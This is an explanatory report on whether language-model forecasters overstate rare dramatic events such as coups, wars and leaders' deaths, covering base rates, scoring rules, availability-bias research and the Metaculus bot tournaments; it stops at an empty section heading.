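# Do language model forecasters overstate dramatic rare events?

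## What it means to overstate a rare event, and how to measure it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. People also use them to predict events. A model can estimate within seconds the probability that a president will die in office before the end of March, or that soldiers will overthrow the government of Mali this year, and it can do the same for thousands of other questions. Public tests of this skill now exist. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) provides a bank of questions about future events on which models and people compete, and Metaculus, a website that gathers forecasts from the public, runs tournaments for automated forecasters.

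Language model forecasters may give too much probability to events that are both rare and vivid, such as the death of a leader, a coup or the outbreak of a war. Newspapers and history books cover such events at length but seldom mention the far more numerous months without them. Psychologists have tied similar errors in people to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

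The suspicion contains two claims, that models overstate the chance of events in general and that they overstate dramatic events more than equally rare dull ones. A model could do the first without the second, and the two errors need different corrections. Lowering all forecasts uniformly corrects a general error, but if drama is the cause, it leaves forecasts of coups too high or pushes forecasts of dull events too low.

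### From question to probability

A forecasting question names an event, a deadline and the rules for deciding whether the event happened. The choice of deadline can change the answer. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), a study of model forecasts about a war still in progress, classified each event by whether it had occurred by the study's cutoff date, and acknowledged that a shorter or longer window could change some of those classifications.

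Most forecasting systems add several steps around the model's forecast. Early on, the system searches for news or documents and gives them to the model. The system in *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) gives the model the question with a related article and asks for at most eight bullet points that would help a forecaster. Another prompt then asks for a probability between 0 and 1. One version of that prompt only tells the model that it is an expert forecaster, while another tells it to weigh base rates heavily and to treat single-source reports with suspicion. The model usually writes out some reasoning before it gives the number, and in that reasoning it may or may not consider how often such events happen.

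Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. Many systems therefore run the model several times and combine the results, and the method of combining them matters a good deal at low probabilities. Three runs that return 1%, 2% and 12% have a mean of 5% and a median of 2%. The geometric mean of the odds, which the forecasting group Samotsvety uses to pool its members' estimates, gives 3%. Rounding can also raise low probabilities, since a system that answers in whole percentages has to turn 0.6% into 1%. Some overstatement of rare events can therefore come from combining and rounding the answers, regardless of what the model has learned about those events.

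### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened per unit of time or per opportunity. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. If a river flooded a town three times in the last 60 years, the base rate is 5% a year and the reference class is those 60 years. If all three floods came in the last 30 years, counting only those years gives 10%. Both rates are correct, and the data don't settle which one fits next year better.

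A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about one in ten of the events it gives a 10% chance occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of any single one. A forecaster overstates rare events when it gives them probabilities higher than the frequency with which they turn out to happen. A forecast above the base rate isn't necessarily an overstatement. If mutinous troops have just surrounded the palace, a 15% chance of a coup is far above the country's historical average but may well be too low. The base rate is useful as a rough estimate of how often events will happen before the outcomes are known.

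The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one question it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Suppose one event in ten happens and a forecaster says 10% every time. The forecast for the event that happens scores 0.81 and the other nine score 0.01 each, for an average of 0.09. A forecaster who says 20% every time scores 0.10, so doubling every probability worsens the score by only 0.01. This difference shrinks further as events become rarer.

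### Three base rates from current data

Data sources mostly report yearly rates, while questions run for three months or ten years. If p is the chance of an event in one period and the risk stays constant, the chance of at least one event in t periods is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^t

because (1 − p)^t is the chance that nothing happens in any of them. At 2% a year, ten years give 18.3%, a little under the 20% that multiplication would suggest. At higher rates multiplication goes badly wrong. A forecaster on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public forecasting site, started from a dataset with an average of 1.65 successful coups a year, worked out an 81% chance of at least one within a calendar year, then halved it to 40% for six months. The formula gives 1 − 0.19^0.5, or 56%.

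The first example is the death in office of a named leader, a man aged 80, within three months. In the US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses mortality rates for 2023, a man of 80 has a 5.56% chance of dying within a year. His chance of dying within three months is therefore about 1 − (1 − 0.0556)^0.25, or 1.4%. The same calculation gives 0.6% for a man of 70, 4.2% for a man of 90 and 1.0% for a woman of 80. These figures cover the general American population, including people who are already gravely ill. A sitting leader is probably healthier than the average man of his age and has better doctors, which would lower the estimate. A risk of assassination or an unexplained hospital stay would raise it.

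The chance that a named person dies is much lower than the chance that at least one person on a list does. Among ten leaders aged 80, the probability that at least one dies within three months is about 13%. The assumption of constant risk also fails over long periods, because people age. Applied to ten years, the formula gives a man of 80 a 44% chance of dying. In the life table, 50,785 men out of an original 100,000 reach 80 and 19,063 reach 90, which makes the chance 62%.

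Coups show how much an answer can depend on the reference class. The most widely used count comes from the political scientists Powell and Thyne, who include only overt and illegal attempts by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. Using these data, Zhu (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, counted 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded, in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year). That is about four attempts and two successful coups per 100 country-years. The share of country-years with any attempt is slightly below 4%, because some countries had more than one attempt in a year.

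Few countries resemble that average. Military regimes account for 5.6% of the country-years in Zhu's paper but over 22% of the coups, which implies a rate of about 16% a year for a military regime. Bolivia had 23 attempts between 1950 and 1984 and none from then until May 2024, when the data end. A plain count for the quiet period gives a rate of zero, which no careful forecaster would state. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small counts, adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, which gives 1/41 for 1985 to 2023. A forecaster can also use more recent history as the reference class. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports eleven coups in Africa from 2020 to 2025, which is 3.4% a year per country across 54 countries.

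| Reference class | Event | Chance per country per year |
|---|---|---|
| All countries since 1950 | Attempt | 4% |
| All countries since 1950 | Success | 2% |
| Military regimes | Attempt | about 16% |
| Personalist regimes (one dominant ruler) | Attempt | about 7% |
| Dominant-party regimes | Attempt | about 3% |
| African countries, 2020–2025 | Success | 3.4% |
| Bolivia, 1950–1984 | Attempt | 48% |
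| Bolivia, 1985–2023 | Attempt | 2.4% (Laplace's rule) |

A country's own recent past deserves particular weight. In the statistical model behind *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, an article from the London School of Economics, a coup within the last five years adds about ten percentage points to the predicted risk. The base rate also depends on how a coup is defined. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 880 realised and attempted coups from 1945 to early 2026, plus 281 conspiracies, while Zhu lists 491 coups for a slightly shorter period. A model that gives 4% to "a coup" in an average country could therefore be twice too high or about right, depending on what the question's rules count.

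The standard historical list of wars between states comes from the Correlates of War project, which counts only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) analysed the 95 wars on that list from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars looked like those of a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant rate. At a rate of 1/1.91 = 0.52 a year, the chance of at least one new war in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.52), or about 41%. Clauset's simulations of the future allow at most one new war a year, and under that simplification the same rate gives a 52% chance.

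A new interstate war somewhere in the world is therefore dramatic but not rare, and a model that gives it a 40% chance is not overstating it. A war between two named countries is rare, but averaging over all pairs of states is a misleading way to estimate its probability. Clauset warns against this method because pairs differ widely in their risk and do not fight independently of one another. About 195 states form nearly 19,000 pairs, so if each war involved one pair and all pairs ran the same risk, any given pair would go to war about once in 36,000 years. That rate is far too low for India and Pakistan, whose own history is a better reference class, though a much smaller one.

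The estimated chance of a large war also depends on the period chosen. Clauset defines large wars as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, the top quarter of the list. One began every 2.7 years on average between 1914 and 1939, and every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003, which gives yearly chances of 31% and 7.5%. The later figure is not necessarily a better guide to the present, because the difference may be due to chance. In Clauset's simulations with a constant rate, a stretch as peaceful as 1940 to 2003 turned up 62% of the time. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) covers a broader set of interstate conflicts from 1815 to 2014. It treats the rate as constant only within each of five eras and finds that it rises over time.

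Uppsala University (2026), in *UCDP*, reported eight interstate conflicts in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, counts four in 2024 and says the trend continued in 2026 with the war between the United States and Iran. These counts can't be used directly as a base rate for new wars. The threshold for a conflict in the Uppsala data is 25 deaths in a year, so the list from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, includes clashes between Thailand and Cambodia as well as Russia's war against Ukraine. The eight are also conflicts under way in 2025, including old ones that had flared up again. Our World in Data's *Number of new conflicts* (2026) excludes such revivals.

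Even the historical lists used to calculate base rates contain errors. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz (2014), in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, concluded that more than 30% of the 95 Correlates of War entries need a correction to at least one key variable, including, in some cases, whether the war took place at all. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne announced that they would substantially revise their coup data in the following weeks. If a model forecasts 3% and the base rate is 2%, the difference may therefore be within the uncertainty of the base rate.

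### Three errors that look alike at low probabilities

Suppose that a model gives 4% to coups that happen 2% of the time. At least three different faults would produce that number.

Upward bias means that forecasts are on average higher than the share of events that happen, whatever the events are. Compression means that probabilities are too close to 50%, as when a forecaster hedges everything, so rare events are overstated and near-certain ones understated. A salience effect is the only one of the three that depends on drama. It is the extra probability a forecaster gives an event because it is vivid or much reported, beyond what an equally rare dull event receives.

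The faults have different effects on other questions. The natural scale for comparing them is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), on which 50% is zero and 2% and 98% are equally far from zero in opposite directions. Moving from 2% to 4% adds 0.71 to the log-odds. We can represent upward bias as adding 0.71 on every question, and compression as multiplying every log-odds value by 0.82, which also turns 2% into 4%. The table shows the effect of each fault when the true probability is different or the event is dull.

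| Question | True probability | With upward bias | With compression | With a salience effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic rare event | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Dull rare event | 2% | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Dull event, even chances | 50% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| Dull near-certain event | 98% | 99% | 96% | 98% |

A test that contains only coups and wars covers only the top row of the table, so it cannot be used to distinguish between the salience effect, upward bias and compression. Adding dull rare events separates the salience effect from the other two, which are general faults. Events near 50% are best for distinguishing upward bias from compression, because the predicted gap between them is 17 points there, compared with three points for the near-certain event.

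The mix of questions can also make compression look like upward bias to an analyst who checks only the average forecast. If most events in a test do not happen, as in tournaments where most questions resolve "no", compression raises most of the forecasts, so the average ends up above the share of events that occurred.

Reversing a question gives another check. Instead of asking whether the president will leave office by 31 March, a researcher can ask whether the president will still be in office on that date. Suppose the true probability is 98%. A lean towards "yes" might raise the forecast to 99%, which makes the dramatic outcome look less likely than it is. Compression might lower the forecast to 96%, and so might a salience effect, if the president's departure is just as salient in the reversed question. Reversal can therefore expose a lean towards "yes", but researchers still need questions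 about dull events to tell salience from compression. A real system may have some of each fault.

### Why a few outcomes settle little

A single event is weak evidence about whether a forecast was too high or too low. A leader's sudden death, for example, does not by itself show that every forecaster except the one who gave it the highest probability was too low. Suppose that true rates of 2% and 4% seem equally likely beforehand. If the event happens, the odds become two to one in favour of 4%. If it does not, they become about 1.02 to one in favour of 2%. Unlikely events also happen when forecasts are correct. A forecaster who correctly gives 2% to each of 50 independent events has a 64% chance of seeing at least one of them happen.

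The Brier score is of little use for detecting overstated small risks. If the true rate is p, the expected score for a forecast f is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². With a true rate of 2%, a forecast of 2% has an expected score of 0.0196 and a forecast of 4% has one of 0.0200. Forecasting 50% when the true rate is 48% adds the same 0.0004 to the expected score. For someone who buys insurance or moves troops based on the forecast, doubling a small risk is the much larger mistake. A logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, reflects this better. Forecasting 4% when the true rate is 2% raises the expected logarithmic score about eight times as much as forecasting 50% when the true rate is 48%. Most published comparisons of language models nonetheless use the Brier score, and a forecaster can have a good overall Brier score while doubling every small risk.

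Checking calibration directly is better, but it takes many questions. Take a model that says 4% each time, when the true rate is 2%. After 100 questions one would expect two events, where four would match the forecasts. Yet with a true rate of 2%, four or more events turn up in 14% of such sets by luck alone. The usual calculation asks how many independent questions are necessary for a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect the discrepancy 80% of the time (its power). In the normal approximation,

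n = [1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98)]² / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 630

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square roots are the standard deviations of a single outcome at the stated rate and at the true rate, and the denominator is the square of the difference between those rates. Among 630 questions, we would expect about 25 events at the stated rate and about 13 at the true rate.

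| Stated forecast | True rate | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | about 1,280 |
| 4% | 2% | about 630 |
| 20% | 10% | about 110 |
| 10% | 2% | about 80 |

Gross exaggeration is therefore fairly easy to detect, but a doubling of a very small risk is hard to detect. Asking once a year whether each of about 195 countries will have a successful coup would take more than three years to produce 630 questions. Those questions also wouldn't be independent, because a crisis in one region can bring down several governments in a few months. If questions came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the test would need 1.9 times as many, or about 1,200. Past events could provide enough questions immediately, but their outcomes may be in the model's training text. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

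### A design that would isolate the salience effect

To test whether drama itself raises a forecast, a researcher needs pairs of events that differ in how dramatic they are and in as little else as possible. Both events in a pair should have the same base rate and time horizon, and the questions about them should be worded alike.

Questions about deaths make the most closely matched pairs. One question asks whether a named head of government, aged 80, will die within three months, and the other asks the same, word for word, about a retired engineer or a little-known composer of the same age, sex and country. The probability from the life table is 1.4% for both. Coups and wars have no such match, but researchers can compare them with undramatic statistical series instead. In a long record of rainfall or a minor price index, they can choose a threshold that the series crossed in 2% of past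 years, which almost exactly matches the base rate of a successful coup. *ForecastBench* already generates questions from data series with fixed templates and sets eight deadlines for each, from seven days to ten years, which shows that the method works on a large scale.

The salience effect is the average difference in log-odds between the dramatic and dull forecasts in each pair. For example, if both events in a pair have a true rate of 2%, the model might give 3% to the dull one and 6% to the dramatic one. The dull forecast is then 0.42 too high in log-odds, which is general error. The dramatic forecast is 0.72 higher than the dull one, which is the salience effect for this pair.

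Unlike a calibration test, this comparison needs only the forecasts, so it can be run before the outcomes are known. It also needs fewer questions, because forecasts vary much less than outcomes that are nearly always "no". If the differences between paired forecasts had a standard deviation of one log-odds unit, about 90 pairs would be enough to detect an average gap of 0.3, roughly the step from 2% to 2.7%.

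This comparison depends on how well the pairs are matched. A model's training data may include the head of government's heart condition but nothing about the engineer's health, in which case a higher forecast for the politician is reasonable, not biased. Researchers can reduce this problem by drawing names at random from lists without looking at the news, and can check for it by following the outcomes over several years. Retrieval can also affect the comparison because searches for a president return far more articles than searches for a composer. Researchers should therefore run each pair both with and without news to separate the effect of training from the effect of the articles.

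No study of this kind on leader deaths, coups or wars seems to have been published yet, though it would be easy to miss one in such a busy field. Existing work on conflict addresses a different question. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models with simple statistical baselines on whether violence will escalate in particular countries, and *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* scores them on the course of a single war. Such results can show that a model is wrong about war, but attributing the error to drama would also require the same model's forecasts of undramatic events, such as rainfall.

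## Availability bias in people and in language models

The idea that vivid events distort estimates of probability comes from experiments on people. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argued in *Availability* that availability, the ease with which examples come to mind, is usually a good guide to frequency because people tend to recall common things more easily. Availability misleads people when examples are easy to recall for some other reason, such as fame, recency or horror.

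In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, participants listened to a list of 39 names. Nineteen belonged to famous people of one sex, and the other 20 belonged to less famous people of the other sex. When asked which sex appeared more often, 80 of 99 participants wrongly chose the one with the famous names. Other participants, who wrote down the names they remembered, recalled more of the famous ones. Since the two groups of names were almost the same size, this comes close to a pure test of salience, though for names people had just heard and not for future events. Across the whole series of experiments, which had 877 participants, Tversky and Kahneman found similar errors in judgments about classes of words and repeated events.

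Psychologists still disagree about what people rely on when they judge from remembered examples. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall occasions on which they had been assertive. Those who had to find six examples later rated themselves as more assertive than those who had to find twelve, which is much harder. The feeling of ease seemed to matter more than the number of examples. It is unclear what would correspond to that feeling in a language model, but a model could well draw on a skewed set of examples, as people do.

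### Judging deaths from 41 causes

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) applied the idea to real risks. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged how often people in the United States die from each of 41 causes. In one version, the researchers told participants the yearly number of deaths from motor vehicle accidents, as a common starting point, and asked them to estimate the number for each of the other 40 causes. In another, participants saw two causes at a time and chose the more frequent one.

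Participants generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. This is a form of compression, although the estimates move toward a middling death toll and not toward 50%. Participants also gave estimates that were too high for tornadoes, floods and homicide, and too low for asthma, diabetes and tuberculosis, compared with their estimates for other causes with the same true frequency. This second error is consistent with a salience effect.

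Some of the best-known results could reflect either availability bias or compression, the tendency to underestimate large numbers and overestimate small ones. According to Read the Sequences' *Availability*, an online essay that discusses the study, participants thought that accidents caused about as many deaths as disease, when disease caused about sixteen times as many. Compression alone would shrink that gap. But compression does not change the order of the causes, so it cannot explain why participants thought that homicide was more common than suicide, when suicide killed more people, or that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed about 20 times as many.

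Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested several sources for these errors, including unequal exposure to different causes of death and differences in how easy they are to remember or imagine. Telling participants to avoid these influences did not help.

The finding about vivid causes has not held up well. *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the original data together with data from later replications. In every dataset, the media gave dramatic causes of death more coverage than their frequency warranted, but participants reliably overestimated dramatic causes compared with undramatic ones only in the 1978 data. Pachur's further analyses suggest that people judge these risks mainly by what has happened to people they know, and less by what they read.

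If counting cases among friends and relatives protects people from distorted coverage, a language model lacks that protection because it learns from text. The weak evidence for a salience effect in people is therefore not much reassurance that models don't have one.

### Political experts and change

Political experts make a related error. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades. Many questions offered three outcomes: the status quo continues, some quantity goes up, or it goes down. The experts tended to give too much probability to change, and simple rules that extrapolated from the past did better than most of the experts. The tendency was strongest among those who explained the world through one big idea, whom Tetlock calls hedgehogs. Some experts defended their false alarms as the right mistake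 to make, because they thought missing a real danger would have been worse.

This record does not establish a salience effect either, because an expert who knows little and gives each of three outcomes a probability of about a third will overstate any rare change, dramatic or not. Tetlock's scenario experiments are more suggestive. Experts who worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan raised their probabilities for so many possibilities that the total exceeded 100%. Imagining an event in detail seems to have made it more believable, which fits the availability hypothesis, but splitting the future into more possibilities could also raise the total by itself.

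### What text teaches about rare events

Writers leave out ordinary facts that readers already know and discuss unusual events at length, so written text is a skewed sample of what happens in the world. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) call this reporting bias in *Event knowledge in large language models* and give it as one reason a model might misjudge unlikely events. People who depend on language for part of their knowledge can have the same problem. Kauf and colleagues cite research in which blind people's beliefs about animal colours matched the poor information that sighted people put into words.

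An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose coups occur in two of 100 country-years. If each coup produces 500 articles, and each of the 98 quiet years produces five that mention the absence of a coup, the coups account for 1,000 of 1,490 articles, or 67% of the articles for 2% of the country-years. A model that took its probabilities directly from these proportions would greatly overestimate the risk of a coup. Its training text also contains lists of coups, mortality tables and papers by political scientists, which may reduce the distortion, but how much remains is an open question.

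Kauf and colleagues tested whether five base models, which are trained only to predict words and not further trained as assistants, assign higher probability to plausible sentences than to implausible ones. They used pairs of sentences that differ in a single respect. In some pairs, the implausible sentence describes something impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". In others, it describes something merely unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". A pair counted as correct if the model gave the plausible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would get half of the pairs right.

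| Who judged | Plausible against impossible | Plausible against unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 95% |
| MPT | 97% | 84% |
| RoBERTa | 98% | 78% |
| BERT | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-J | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-2 | 95% | 74% |

(The perfect human score is partly a result of the method, since the researchers excluded participants who did not rate the possible events as clearly more plausible than the impossible ones.)

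Reporting bias would explain the gap between the two columns. Almost nobody writes about laptops buying teachers, so the models give such sentences low probabilities. People do write about unlikely events, and more often than those events happen, which makes them seem more common than they are.

There are other explanations, however. A model can learn from grammar alone that "bought" needs a living subject, which rules out a laptop buying something, but no such rule excludes a boy who tutors his nanny. The models were also sensitive to wording. When Kauf and colleagues replaced the words of a sentence with near-synonyms, the models' old and new scores correlated at 0.56 at most, compared with 0.90 for human ratings. Some of the mistakes may therefore have more to do with rare words than with rare events. Accuracy on unlikely events also rose with model size, and the largest model tested,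 MPT, has 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.

Even a clear result would not carry over directly to forecasting, because how likely a model is to write a sentence can differ from how likely it judges the event to be. A model may readily produce the words "the president has died", because journalists have written them many times, and still give a 1% chance when asked whether a particular president will die by March.

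The unlikely events in these sentences are also odd rather than dramatic. If reporting bias is the cause, models should overstate the rare events that people write about, not rare events in general. Hardly anyone will report that an obscure price index has crossed some threshold once in 50 years, so reporting bias wouldn't lead a model to overestimate the chance of it happening again. Reporting bias would therefore explain a salience effect much better than it would explain upward bias or compression.

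### Direct tests on models

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including availability. They wrote a template for each bias and had OpenAI's GPT-4o fill it in for 200 situations in which a manager must make a decision. Five variations per situation gave 1,000 tests for each bias.

In the availability test, a model estimates the probability of an outcome twice, and the second prompt adds a recent example of that outcome. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reprints one such pair of prompts, in which the model plays a marketing manager and estimates how likely a planned line of eco-friendly cleaning products is to succeed. The second prompt mentions that another company recently launched a similar line and increased its market share by 25%.

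The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. An increase from 60% to 70% scores 10/70, or 0.14. GPT-4o averaged about 0.13 on availability, a modest effect in the expected direction. The same model scored 0.60 on anchoring, the influence of an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand, and 0.48 on framing, where the same fact is presented in positive or negative terms.

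The test provides very little information about rare events, because the possible answers run from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. A model that puts the chance of a coup at 2% has to choose 0% or 10%. An increase from 2% to 4% would most likely not change the answer, since both round to 0%. If the added example did move the answer from 0% to 10%, the score would jump to its maximum of 1.

A higher answer is also not necessarily a mistake. A competitor's success is evidence that customers want the product. A manager who knew of ten comparable launches, six of them successful, would reasonably go from 60% to 64% after hearing about an eleventh that succeeded. The test counts any such increase as bias. It varies recent information, much as a news article would, but not how dramatic the outcome is. A score of 0.13 could therefore come from sensible updating, availability bias or both.

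*CogBias* reuses these tests as part of a larger benchmark, with three models. The manipulations changed the average answer by −4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, −7.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and −2.7 for Qwen2.5 72B. These negative averages do not show that models are immune to availability bias, because they combine tests of 30 different biases, and an anchor, for example, can move an answer in either direction. Huang and colleagues list availability among the biases that their benchmark does not cover, although the tests they borrowed include it. They classified an answer as biased when it moved by more than ten points, and 19.8% of answers met that criterion.

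The researchers tried to reduce these biases with a prompt that told the models to think carefully and rely on objective facts, but it lowered accuracy on the judgment tests by 4.4 points. The effect varied widely by bias, with accuracy rising 6.6 points for framing and falling 21 points for hyperbolic discounting, an excessive preference for immediate rewards. People in the lethal-events study also could not correct themselves when told to, though the two failures may have different causes.

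*CogBias* comes closest to addressing vividness in its analysis of the models' internal activity. Huang and colleagues wrote two versions of a short text about events that are easy to recall because they are vivid, recent or emotionally striking. One version says that such events often feel more frequent than they are, and the other says that ease of recall is not a reliable guide to frequency, so both warn against overestimating these events. A simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity which version the model had received, with 98.2% accuracy. This shows that the models represent the difference between the two texts, but not that they overestimate vivid events.

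The researchers then altered the internal activity of two of the models to weaken the biases, a technique known as activation steering. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%. But for this group of biases they measured whether the order of two options affected a model's choice, which doesn't involve judging how often events happen. Altering the activity in random directions also reduced the share of biased answers, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better.

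Giving the 1978 questionnaire to a language model has the same weakness as asking it about past events. The training text includes official death statistics, so a good score might reflect only memorization.

### Small samples pulled toward the middle

A model can overstate the probability of rare events even if vividness plays no part. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths asked four models for probabilities that should be consistent with one another. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, all now several generations old. The questions covered 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather on a random day in England, such as rain and cold. The rest were about politics, the economy and technology, and included a US war in the Middle East and a major terrorist attack in the United States. For each pair, the researchers asked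 about each event alone and about combinations of the two.

The rules of probability limit the answers. The chance of A plus the chance of B without A must equal the chance that at least one of them happens, so

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The result was typically above zero for all four models. Zhu and Griffiths tried eight such sums. The result was close to zero when a sum had as many terms added as subtracted, higher when one more term was added than subtracted, and higher again when there were two more. People's answers show the same pattern, which is what one would expect if each answer were too high by a similar amount.

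Zhu and Griffiths explain the surplus with the Bayesian sampler, a theory that psychologists developed for human judgment. According to this theory, a person who estimates a probability first calls up a small number of cases, N, and counts how many of them contain the event. A few cases are weak evidence, so the person combines the count with a prior belief that leans toward the middle. The prior works like 2b extra cases, b with the event and b without it. If x of the N cases contain the event, the estimate is (x + b)/(N + 2b). When the true probability is p, x is Np on average, which gives

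expected estimate = (Np + b) / (N + 2b)

With b = 1 this is Laplace's rule of succession, the same correction that gave Bolivia a 2.4% yearly chance of a coup attempt after 39 years without one. The correction is reasonable when the N cases are all the available information, but it harms the estimate when much better information exists and the estimate uses only a small part of it.

For an event with a true probability of 2%, ten cases and b = 1 give an expected estimate of (0.2 + 1)/12, or 10%. This is five times the true probability, and it would be the same whether the event were a coup or a rainy day. The table shows the expected estimate for three sample sizes, all with b = 1.

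| True probability | N = 10 | N = 46 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.4% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 2% | 10% | 4% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 17% | 12% | 11% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 98% | 90% | 96% | 97% |

This also compresses the estimates, but it raises very low probabilities more than shrinking the log-odds does. Multiplying log-odds by 0.82 turns 2% into 4% and 0.1% into 0.35%. The sampler with N = 46 also turns 2% into 4%, but it turns 0.1% into 2.2%. On average, its estimates cannot fall below b/(N + 2b), which is 8.3% for ten cases. Someone who compared such a forecaster's answers for very rare events with the base rates would find them greatly exaggerated, and might well attribute this to the events being dramatic if they were all wars and assassinations.

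The formula also reproduces the surplus in the sums. Suppose A has a true probability of 2% and B without A has a probability of 3%, so the chance of at least one is 5%. With N = 10, the expected estimates are 10%, 10.8% and 12.5%. The first two add up to 20.8%, 8.3 points more than the third. A surplus also appears when a forecaster divides the future into many possibilities. Ten mutually exclusive outcomes with a 10% chance each would receive estimates of about 17% each, for a total of 167%. Tetlock's experts, whose probabilities for different scenarios added up to more than 100%, may have been doing something similar.

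The values N = 10 and b = 1 are illustrative, not measurements of any model. The sums alone do not prove compression, because a forecaster with an upward bias that added 8.3 points to every answer would produce the same surplus.

Zhu and Griffiths found some further evidence by asking each question five times, with the models choosing words partly at random. The answers varied most when their average was near the middle and least when it was near 0% or 100%, as they do for people and as the sampler predicts. The curve for this relationship was narrower for smaller models, which suggests that their answers were pulled toward the middle from both ends. A competing theory produces much the same results without any prior belief. It assumes that people recall cases correctly but misread some at random, which also moves estimates toward the middle. The data do not distinguish between the two theories.

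It is less certain that language models do anything like sampling internally. Zhu and Griffiths argue that learning to predict the next word is implicitly a form of Bayesian inference. Their argument assumes that the order of the data does not matter, which they acknowledge may not strictly hold for words in a text. The formula can still describe the answers well even if the proposed mechanism is wrong.

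If it is a good description, running a model many times and averaging the results will not correct the overestimate. With N = 10, b = 1 and a true probability of 2%, single estimates have a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Averaging reduces the scatter, but only a larger N or a weaker prior lowers the mean. The larger models in the study had smaller surpluses and less scatter than the smaller ones from the same developers, as they would if they drew on more cases (a larger N), so the error may well have shrunk in newer systems.

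The sampler and reporting bias could also operate together if the cases a model draws on come from a skewed memory. Say the true probability is 2% for both a coup and a dull event, but coups make up 5% of the relevant cases in memory because people write about them more. With N = 10 and b = 1, the coup would get 12.5% and the dull event 10%. In this example, compression causes most of the error. It also hides much of the salience effect by shrinking the log-odds gap between the two events from 0.95 in memory to 0.25 in the answers. A test that found only a small difference between dramatic and dull events could therefore miss a considerable distortion in what the model has learned, and correcting the compression afterwards would reveal it.

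## The Metaculus bot tournaments, 2024 to 2026

Since July 2024, Metaculus has run tournaments for bots, which are automated systems built on language models. The bots forecast real events whose outcomes are not yet known, so the answers cannot be in the models' training text. The questions include how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter and whether March will be the warmest on record.

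### Hidden forecasts and a common score

Hobbyists, students and companies enter most of the bots. Metaculus adds in-house bots that share one prompt and differ mainly in the underlying model. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their forecasting record, answer about 100 of the same questions each season. Bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts. In spring 2026 the Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, while the bots had only the last hour and a half. Because the Pros can work as a team, they are harder to beat than ten people forecasting separately.

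Metaculus chooses the bot team by ranking all bots on the questions that the Pros do not answer and taking the top ten. A bot therefore cannot get onto the team through luck on the shared questions. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score for a question that resolves "yes" is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

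and for a question that resolves "no", the same formula uses the probabilities of "no". Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. Suppose the bots give 4% to an event and the Pros give 2%. If the event happens, the bots gain 69 points. If it does not, they lose 2.

In the 2024 tournaments, Metaculus also gave related questions less weight. For example, it had asked whether mpox would reach each of 15 countries, and those outcomes depend largely on whether the disease spreads at all. In a group of three questions about different thresholds for the same quantity, each counted half. On a provisional leaderboard, the weights lifted an in-house bot running GPT-4o from 13th place to 6th, partly because it had done badly on three questions about geomagnetic storms, which now counted less. A bot's ranking can therefore depend heavily on a few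 unusual events.

### The third quarter of 2024

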